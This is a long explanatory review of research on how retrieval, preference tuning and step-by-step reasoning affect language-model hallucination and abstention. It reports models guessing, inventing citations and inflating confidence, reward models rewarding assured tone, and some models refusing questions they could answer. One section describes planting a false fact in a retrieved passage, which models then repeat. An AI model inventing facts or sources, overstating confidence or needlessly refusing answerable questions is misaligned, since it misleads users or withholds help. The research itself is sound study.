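Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, and Kurt Shuster and colleagues reported a year later that it reduced hallucination in conversation. Researchers have since tested many models with and without documents, and the documents usually raise accuracy. Results vary much more on whether models still abstain when the documents don't contain the answer.

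### How much search can add

One of the largest recent gains is on SimpleQA. Without web access, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that the model can reach 95.1% accuracy with web search, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong. The two figures come from separate tests, but different test conditions are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap in accuracy. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are thought to contain errors, so almost no further improvement is possible.

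SimpleQA suits search unusually well because a search engine often only has to find the page that states the answer. Search helps less when a question requires several facts, when no page has the answer, or when the model must write at length and cite its sources.

### When the documents contain enough to answer

When a model answers wrongly with documents in its prompt, the documents may have lacked the information or the model may have failed to use it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these causes in *Sufficient Context*, a study done largely at Google. They call a context sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the documents. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the documents add that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes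 sufficient.

The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a working product could apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a document with a false answer can count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labeled questions in bulk by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, written instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test items, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the documents contained the reference answer.

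They then tested models on three datasets:

- FreshQA has questions whose answers can change over time, with hand-picked web pages. They used 452 of its questions, and the context was sufficient for 77.4%.
- Musique has questions that require combining two to four facts, each with 20 text snippets. They sampled 500, and the context was sufficient for 44.6%.
- HotpotQA has questions about Wikipedia articles. They sampled 500 and retrieved five snippets for each, and the context was sufficient for about 44%.

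Retrieval raised overall accuracy and reduced abstention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The paper doesn't say which dataset these figures come from. Gemini's 100% matches the paper's figure for FreshQA, but Claude's 52% doesn't fit that dataset, because the paper's other results imply that Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA questions correctly with documents. The size of the fall in abstention is therefore less certain than the fall itself.

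A model can reasonably decline a question about recent events when it has no documents and answer it once it has the right page, so a fall in abstention isn't necessarily a fault. The harm comes when abstentions turn into wrong answers, which only a full breakdown of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions can show. Joren and colleagues give this breakdown for Mistral 7B, a small open model. On Musique, retrieval raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8% and cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. The share of its answers that were wrong therefore fell from 91% to 67%, while its guess rate rose from 68% to 83%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2% and abstentions rose slightly, so both rates fell.

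The 115 hand-labelled items show how larger models behaved with each kind of context, but the two groups are small, with 63 and 52 items.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context: correct | 85.7% | 82.5% | 84.1% |
| Sufficient context: abstained | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Sufficient context: wrong | 3.2% | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| Insufficient context: correct | 9.6% | 23.1% | 9.6% |
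| Insufficient context: abstained | 53.8% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Insufficient context: wrong | 36.5% | 15.4% | 40.4% |

With sufficient context, Claude had almost the same accuracy as the other two models but made far fewer errors, because it abstained more often. With insufficient context, all three abstained on at least half of the items, but Gemini and Claude still answered more than a third incorrectly.

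Even with sufficient context, a model can read the document correctly and be marked wrong because the benchmark gives a different answer. It can also have all the necessary facts but fail to combine them, particularly when the question needs several steps or some arithmetic. The automatic rater makes mistakes too. In a substantial number of cases, Joren and colleagues could not determine why the answer was marked wrong.

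Models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In others, the documents supplied one missing fact and the model could supply the rest without them. A model that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

Joren and colleagues fed the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its chance of being right into a simple statistical model that predicted hallucinations. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Fine-tuning worked badly. After training on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which had "I don't know" as the answer, Mistral abstained on only 1–2% of Musique questions and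 got about 75% wrong.

### Newer models on questions that search can't answer

The models in that study date from 2024. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine mostly newer models with and without search. Half of its 1,188 questions are answerable and half are not. The unanswerable ones concern unknown facts such as future events, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The right response to these is to abstain, point out the problem or ask for clarification, so a drop in abstention on them means worse performance.

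Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the average share of correct abstentions fell from a reported 54.7% to 47.7%, although the nine models' scores without search average 53.6%. Much of the fall comes from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Kimi-K2, a large Chinese model, improved by half a point, while GPT-4o-mini fell by about six points.

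The newer results therefore show an effect in the same direction as Joren and colleagues found, but it is small for most models. A bigger problem is that even without search, these models failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions.

When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but it kept abstaining less often on unanswerable ones. They suggest that a model may treat an unanswerable question as one that needs more searching. Web pages seldom mention that something is unknown, and only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Six models correctly abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved evidence indicated this, but only 16–20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer.

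### The instruction matters as well as the documents

A model's response to unhelpful documents also depends on the instructions in its prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known people and places. Fasolino instructed the model to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". In a control test where the model received three true passages on unrelated topics, it abstained in all 147 runs.

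With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the same model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly and never abstained. With passages that the retriever had chosen for each question, it answered 77.6% correctly and abstained on 12.2%. For instance, it named Colin Kaepernick's team without passages but replied "Not enough information" when the retriever missed the relevant passage. The instructions also differed, so the six-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. But the results with irrelevant passages show that a small model can follow an instruction to abstain, even on questions it can answer correctly without passages.

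The prompt in *Sufficient Context* also told models to use only the search results, but it gave them no way to say that the results were inadequate and required every response to end with "The answer is:". That wording may have encouraged some of the guessing. The insufficient contexts in that study also often contained part of the answer, which makes guessing more tempting than it is with three passages about something else. These differences help explain why one study found so much guessing and the other found none.

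A stricter instruction can also make models abstain too often. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models given only irrelevant documents often refuse questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Whether this is a fault depends on the product. A legal research tool should probably not answer from memory when its search fails, whereas a general assistant could answer and say that it found no source.

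A test of current models suggests that prompt wording still matters a great deal. *Calling the AI bluff*, published in September 2026 by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI services, tested 16 models on extracting details from web pages where the requested detail was missing but something similar was present, such as an old price in place of the current one. The models invented 70.7% of the missing details when they weren't told not to guess, and 20.2% when they were. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 inventions on 36 pages to 6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 14 to 1.

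This was a single run on a small set of pages, and the publisher has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the pages and models were the same in both conditions, so the difference can't come from better documents or more knowledge. Xie and colleagues found a smaller effect when they told six search-enabled models that abstaining was acceptable. Correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

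### Long answers with citations

Most of these experiments use short answers. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test conversations in which a model must explain something and support it with sources. It has 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

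A judging system then extracts individual claims from the answers and searches for the cited sources. It reads the full text where necessary, including PDFs, because search snippets often don't show whether a source supports a detailed claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the content. For coding, the judge looks for invented packages, functions or arguments, and any one of these makes the whole response count as a hallucination. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues tested 100 seed questions in each of the three other fields and sampled up to five claims per answer.

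The judge agreed with two human annotators on about 120 claims about research papers 97% of the time on whether the reference was right, and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support, so some of these decisions are hard for people too.

HalluHard mainly checks claims against a document, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Outside coding, its hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. This rate is closest to the share of answered questions that a model gets wrong, and it gives a model no direct credit for leaving out claims it is unsure of.

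Fan and colleagues ran two models both ways, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
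| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate rose slightly for Opus on coding and for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions, but given the number of responses and claims in each test, both increases could be due to chance. The large reductions were on research papers and medical guidelines, where about three quarters or more of the models' claims failed without search.

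For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Search reduced this from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates leaves the claims that cited a correct reference but were not supported by it. That share fell from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, from 47.2% to 46.2%. Because GPT-5.2-thinking cited many more correct references with search, the proportion of its correctly referenced claims that were unsupported still fell, from about 66% to 49%.

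This may be largely because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may have found the right paper, seen only its title or summary, and filled in the details. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often and GPT cited research papers more often, so part of Claude's lower rate probably comes from its choice of sources rather than from more careful reading.

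Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again when the model was asked follow-up questions. The prompt includes the model's earlier answers, so the model can use an invented citation as a source.

### Where retrieval fails and what grading could change

Changes to grading would not affect a failed search, a wrong source and a misread source equally.

In practice, searches often find nothing useful. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes tests by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues in which six models with web search answered questions about the news, and they were weakest at finding the relevant reports. A better search engine would make such failures less common. When a search does fail, the model has to choose between guessing and abstaining, so grading could have a large effect. Some researchers have already trained search agents to abstain.

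Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues found that models answering a separate set of 350 short questions abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. They suggest that models have seen traces of the obscure items, so a guess has some chance of being right and is worth making. However, they didn't vary the scoring, so the experiment can't show that the reward for guessing caused the difference. Partial knowledge could also have made the models overconfident.

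A wrong source is harder to deal with, as Setiawan (2026) showed in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Setiawan gave three small models the same questions with different passages. In one condition, all five passages were relevant to the topic but none contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one of the five passages with a false one, for example by changing the name of a song's singer from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. In both conditions the right response was to abstain, and the prompt told the models to do so if the passages didn't contain enough information.

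The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when given the false passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or fact and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. This makes sense because a fluent false passage contains enough information to support an answer, so it meets the definition of sufficient context.

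Setiawan also had each model answer without documents and abstain if that answer conflicted with the one it gave with documents. This reduced answers based on the false passages to 13.3%. But with good passages, the models answered only 33.4% of questions, down from 79.3%, because their unaided answers were often wrong. Without any passages, the models got only 12% of the questions used in the false-passage test right, so they usually had nothing reliable to check a passage against.

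An error penalty would not help much here, because a model with no evidence against the passage would still answer confidently. A penalty would be more useful when the search returned conflicting sources, because the conflict should lower the model's confidence. Setiawan's test did not include this case, since none of the other passages contradicted the false one. He cites an estimate that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information, so real searches would sometimes give a model reason to be less confident. His models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at detecting a false statement using what they learned in training.

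A model that misreads a good source loses points even under right-or-wrong grading, so developers already have a reason to reduce this failure. An error penalty would further encourage models to reread the page or abstain when the text is hard to interpret. On short questions, grading only the final answer doesn't show whether the model found it in the source or already knew it. For long answers, grading each claim against its citation, as HalluHard does, would be the more useful change. It would penalise a model for citing a real paper for details the model had never read, which a test of final answers would miss.

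## Experiments on tuning by human preference

Preference tuning works mainly by changing which claims a model makes and when it abstains, because unlike retrieval, it seldom gives the model facts it lacks. Experiments have found both large reductions and large increases in hallucination, depending on what the judges rewarded.

### How a rater becomes a grader

Training fits the reward model r to each pair of responses by lowering

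loss = −log P(people prefer the chosen response)

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model written out, reinforcement learning then maximises the average of

r(response) − β × log[P_tuned(response) / P_start(response)]

where P_start and P_tuned are the probabilities of the response before and after tuning. The best possible solution has a simple form:

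P_tuned(response) is proportional to P_start(response) × e^(r(response)/β)

Suppose a model abstains on a question 20% of the time and guesses otherwise, and β is 0.5. The fully tuned model abstains about 3% of the time if the reward model scores the guess one point above "I don't know", and about 65% of the time if it scores "I don't know" one point higher. Many of the experiments below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which is designed to reach the same solution by training directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

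The reward gap depends on what raters can check. Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer to "I don't know" unless they recognise it as false, and they catch a share c of false answers. If the model is right with probability p, its answer wins a share 1 − c(1 − p) of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones will learn to favour guessing whenever that share is above one half. If the rater catches every error, that happens when p is above 50%, the same confidence threshold as with an error penalty of 1. If the rater catches 80% of errors, the threshold falls to 37.5%. A rater who catches half or fewer rewards guessing however unlikely the model is to be right.

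A rater who favors confident answers and misses some false ones is a worse grader than a benchmark with an answer key, because a falsehood the rater misses scores as well as the truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that real raters behave much like this, marking down admissions of uncertainty and often choosing a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. The essay doesn't test this claim. Developers can also tell raters to put accuracy ahead of confidence, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

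### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's responses, four to nine at a time. They used the objective above, plus a term that rewarded the model for still predicting pretraining text well.

The clearest benefit was on closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. Human judgments should work best on these tasks, because a rater can check a summary against the source text. But InstructGPT was trained on example answers as well as human preferences, and GPT-3 on neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much the preferences contributed.

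Evidence of improvement on facts about the world was weaker. According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But according to the results section, the improvements were "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

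### Longer answers and more false claims

In three later experiments, judges compared responses for helpfulness or for accuracy, and the results differed sharply. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed Meta's Llama-2 70B through each stage of training and counted the claims in its biographies of 183 people. The fine-tuned model itself judged helpfulness, so the feedback came from AI rather than human raters.

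| Llama-2 70B | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Then tuned for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME, tuned for helpfulness and accuracy | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Tuning for helpfulness added about eight false claims per biography, but the share of claims that were correct fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Most of the added false claims came from the biographies being about a fifth longer. Judges preferred the tuned model to its predecessor in 73% of comparisons on general instructions.

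FLAME changed both stages of tuning. For requests that call for facts, it replaced the human-written example answers with the base model's own. It then added preference pairs in which the preferred response had a larger share of its claims supported by retrieved documents. The final model made 6.5 fewer false claims than the one tuned only for helpfulness, and judges found it about equally helpful. But FLAME's preference stage still raised false claims from 19.5 to 28.5 and correct ones from 19.9 to 25.9.

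The result is clearer when the preferences leave out helpfulness. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several biographies of each person from a model and scored them automatically for accuracy. They then used DPO with the more accurate biography in each pair as the preferred one. One version of the scoring checked claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence.

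Before this tuning, Llama-2 7B made 12.2 correct and 5.2 false claims per biography. The Wikipedia version made 17.1 correct and 2.0 false. The confidence version made 11.3 correct and 2.1 false, removing about three false claims for each true one lost. It used no outside source of facts, so the model's own uncertainty was enough to identify most of the claims it dropped. Human fact-checkers confirmed that the Wikipedia version improved an earlier Llama model, raising the share of correct claims from 58% to 85%.

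The two studies differ on whether Llama-2-Chat, which Meta tuned on human preferences, is more accurate than their own fine-tuned models. Tian and colleagues found 75% of the 7B version's claims correct, compared with 70% for their model. Lin and colleagues found 33% correct for the 70B version, compared with 45% for theirs. Tian and colleagues asked about well-known people, while Lin and colleagues included obscure ones. This may explain much of the difference, because a model tuned to give detail will do well when it has learned the details.

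Newer work corrects ordinary preference data instead of replacing it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) labelled each response as factual or not and swapped any pair whose preferred response was less factual. They also gave extra weight to pairs where only one response was factual. This beat standard DPO across seven open models, and on Qwen3-8B the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The method directly addresses the rater's weakness because someone or something else checks the facts.

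### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Tuning a model to prefer more accurate text can make it less accurate. In a pilot study for FLAME, Lin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-2 7B prefer biographies written with retrieved documents over those it wrote without them. The preferred biographies were clearly more accurate, but after tuning, the model made 34.9 false claims per biography, up from 23.7, and slightly fewer correct ones. The likely reason is that the preferred biographies contained facts the model had never learned, so it learned to state details of that kind without learning the facts.

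Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had studied the same problem in supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually comes before preference tuning. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question many times with different worked examples, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

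The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. With 50 passes it learned them all and got worse at other questions. A simple regression summarised the pattern:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / training set)

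In the extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts and stopped early correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best, but after 50 passes over the training data it answered only 55.8%.

Training on unfamiliar facts may increase hallucination by teaching the model a general habit of answering without knowledge, or by damaging its knowledge of old facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found strong evidence of damage. When they trained on known and unknown facts together, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts. Invented facts about places with realistic names caused heavy forgetting, while up to a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. Both kinds train the model to answer questions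 about things it has never seen, so a general habit of answering can't explain the difference.

A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, similar to the β term in preference tuning, cut the loss to about 2 points without slowing the learning of new facts much. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions the model could originally answer, so their result doesn't rule out that the model learned to guess on the rest.

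Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found signs of this habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, varying only how many of the factual claims in the answers were already in the base model's knowledge. They then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

| Share of known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims in total | Share of claims supported |
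|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but the refusals had little effect when other examples contained facts unfamiliar to the model. Earlier research cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar training examples. The model that refused most also gave far fewer correct facts in total, so a developer who wanted informative biographies might still choose one of the others.

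Becker and colleagues also tried FLAME's approach of training on the base model's own answers and found no benefit, perhaps because those answers contain hallucinations too. Removing claims that the base model couldn't consistently recall worked much better.

### False statements inside rewarded responses

A reward for a whole response reinforces every sentence in it, including false ones. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) measured the consequences in reasoning training that used no preference judgments and based the reward on the final answer.

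Researchers trained six open models on questions about stories and general knowledge. From responses with a correct final answer, they took a false statement the model had made while reasoning and used it as an option in a multiple-choice question. After training had rewarded the response, the models chose the falsehood 4.8 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from held-out questions, which received no reward, the increase was 0.2 points. Whether the model had retracted the falsehood later in its reasoning made almost no difference.

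Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one of the other options with "None of the above". Models chose it about 30% of the time before the reward and 22% afterwards, a fall of 7.2 points. On held-out questions, the average change was under 0.1 points, but individual models moved by up to 5 points in either direction. The smaller falls are therefore uncertain for any single model, although the rate fell in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. By contrast, models became more likely to reject false statements from responses with a wrong final answer.

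Choosing "None of the above" asserts that the listed answers are wrong, so it is not quite an abstention. The test also shows what a model picks from a list, which may differ from what it would write without one. Preference tuning could have the same effect, because a reward model also scores the response as a whole, but this experiment doesn't test that.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) changes preference tuning so that the model learns only from the true sentences in a preferred response and isn't penalised for true sentences in a rejected one. By one automatic measure, 77.5% of its output was factual, compared with 56.8% for the method of Tian and colleagues. By another, the scores were 25.6% and 22.7%. Mask-DPO therefore did better on both measures, but its lead was 20.7 percentage points on the first and only 2.9 on the second.

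### Confidence after tuning

The best-known evidence that preference tuning harms calibration is still OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this harm as a general problem and notes that calibration can worsen while accuracy improves.

The tuning objective makes such a change likely. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward model scores the first one point higher. With β at 0.5, full tuning raises the first answer's probability to about 92%, though it is no more likely to be true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar explanation from earlier research called preference collapse, where tuning concentrates probability on preferred answers and neglects alternatives that could be correct.

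A model can also state its confidence in words, and reward models favour statements of high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first compared two open models with their preference-tuned versions on common-sense questions, asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. The untuned models' scores varied, while the tuned models' scores clustered near the top of the scale.

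Leng and colleagues then tested reward models on pairs of responses in which one was already marked as preferred and the other as rejected. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in stated confidence, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether the response was good or bad. When the rejected response had a high confidence score and the preferred one a low score, the reward models chose the rejected response much more often than before. They give detailed results for three reward models, including one built into a DPO-tuned model.

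Raters may not have taught this bias directly. Leng and colleagues point out that reward-model training data seldom contains confidence scores, so the reward models probably generalised from something else, such as a preference for an assured tone.

The first correction trains the reward model further on copies of responses with high and low confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. On school mathematics problems, tuning Llama 3 8B with this reward model reduced calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with standard tuning.

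The second correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during tuning:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and r is the reward for the response with the confidence score removed. At 90% stated confidence, a response one point above average gains 0.8 and a response one point below average loses 0.8. Because the formula is linear in s, the expected reward is always highest at either full or zero confidence, so a model has no reason to report 70% when 70% is right.

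Both corrections treat a response that people liked as correct, without checking any facts, so a persuasive falsehood would also get high confidence. They should work best where raters can recognise the right answer.

### Whether tuned models abstain more or less

InstructGPT became more cautious, sometimes too cautious. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result could not be predicted accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", which led the reward model to favour hedging. When both models were prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT also tended to decline to answer where GPT-3 would state a falsehood.

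During training, InstructGPT's labellers were told to prioritise helpfulness when it conflicted with truthfulness, but in the final evaluation they were told to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. For example, it gave several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the training prompts contained too few questions with false premises.

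Abstention rose much more in a more recent model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of its training. Becker and colleagues found that it refused to write 9 of 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after DPO and 229 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The supported share of its claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% during the DPO stage.

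These figures imply that the biographies the model wrote contained about 21 unsupported claims each on average, both before and after DPO, while supported claims per biography rose from about 9 to 17. The total number of unsupported claims fell by about 40%, almost entirely because the model declined to write about many more people. On a broader test on subjects such as computing, finance and geography, refusals rose only from 7 to 25 out of 500, and the share of supported claims fell from 77.9% to 76.6%.

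Preference tuning can make a model more or less likely to abstain. It reliably reduces errors that judges can check and the model can avoid using information it already has, such as unsupported additions to a summary or claims it is unsure of. It adds errors when judges reward details they haven't verified. Developers have a commercial reason to leave such rewards in place if they want to please users who like confident answers.

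The effect of the raters' instructions is still hard to isolate because InstructGPT, FLAME and OLMo 3 differ in their base models, prompts and judges as well as in what their training rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different labelling instructions change a model's behaviour. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same pairs of responses and tell only one group to prefer "I don't know" to any answer they couldn't verify. Some developers reward abstention directly instead of relying on raters to prefer it.

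## Experiments on step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning clearly fixes errors such as miscounted letters, where the prompt contains all the information the model needs. Errors are harder to fix when the model has to recall facts or when the question has no answer.

In experiments, when an already trained model reasons before answering, the answers it gives are usually more reliable. Reasoning for longer mostly changes how often the model answers rather than abstains. Training a model to reason often makes it abstain less often.

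### Reasoning switched on or off

The cleanest comparisons use models that can answer with or without reasoning, because the weights, and therefore the stored knowledge, stay the same. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared six such models on SimpleQA without web access. In each cell of the table, the first figure is with reasoning off and the second is with a modest amount of reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

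| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
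| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

With reasoning on, the share of answered questions that were wrong fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but the fall was large only for the two GPT-5 models. Claude Sonnet 4's prompt also changed when reasoning was on, with an added instruction to use its whole thinking allowance.

The same researchers repeated the comparison on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. This time, wrong among answered fell for all six models with reasoning. GPT-5's correct share rose the most, from 14.6% to 64.9%, but its wrong share also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%. It abstained on 75% of the questions without reasoning and only 20% with it. Its wrong among answered, calculated from these results, fell from 42% to 19%, and its guess rate rose from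 12% to 44%.

Across the twelve comparisons, reasoning tended to move abstention rates towards the middle. In all five cases where a model abstained on fewer than 30% of questions without reasoning, it abstained more with reasoning, while in six of the other seven it abstained less. Whether a study finds that reasoning adds or removes errors may therefore depend a good deal on how often the model abstained without it, which depends partly on the prompt.

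Recalling a single fact involves no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, all three models were more likely to produce the right answer at least once. The benefit was no greater on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a question into parts can't be the main explanation.

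Further tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed to two causes. The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. More filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and then lowered it. The second is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. The model misnamed the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but gave the right name after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the facts from that list without the answer.

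However, the facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, chains containing only true facts ended in a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but some of it remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question. Keeping only chains with true facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, leaving most of the errors in place.

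### Longer or shorter reasoning

Most of the study by Zhao and colleagues concerns how long a model reasons once reasoning is on. They tested 14 models, without documents or search, on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up, and all of FRAMES. They varied the length of reasoning through the model's effort setting or its limit on thinking tokens. For open models with neither, they added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which makes it continue.

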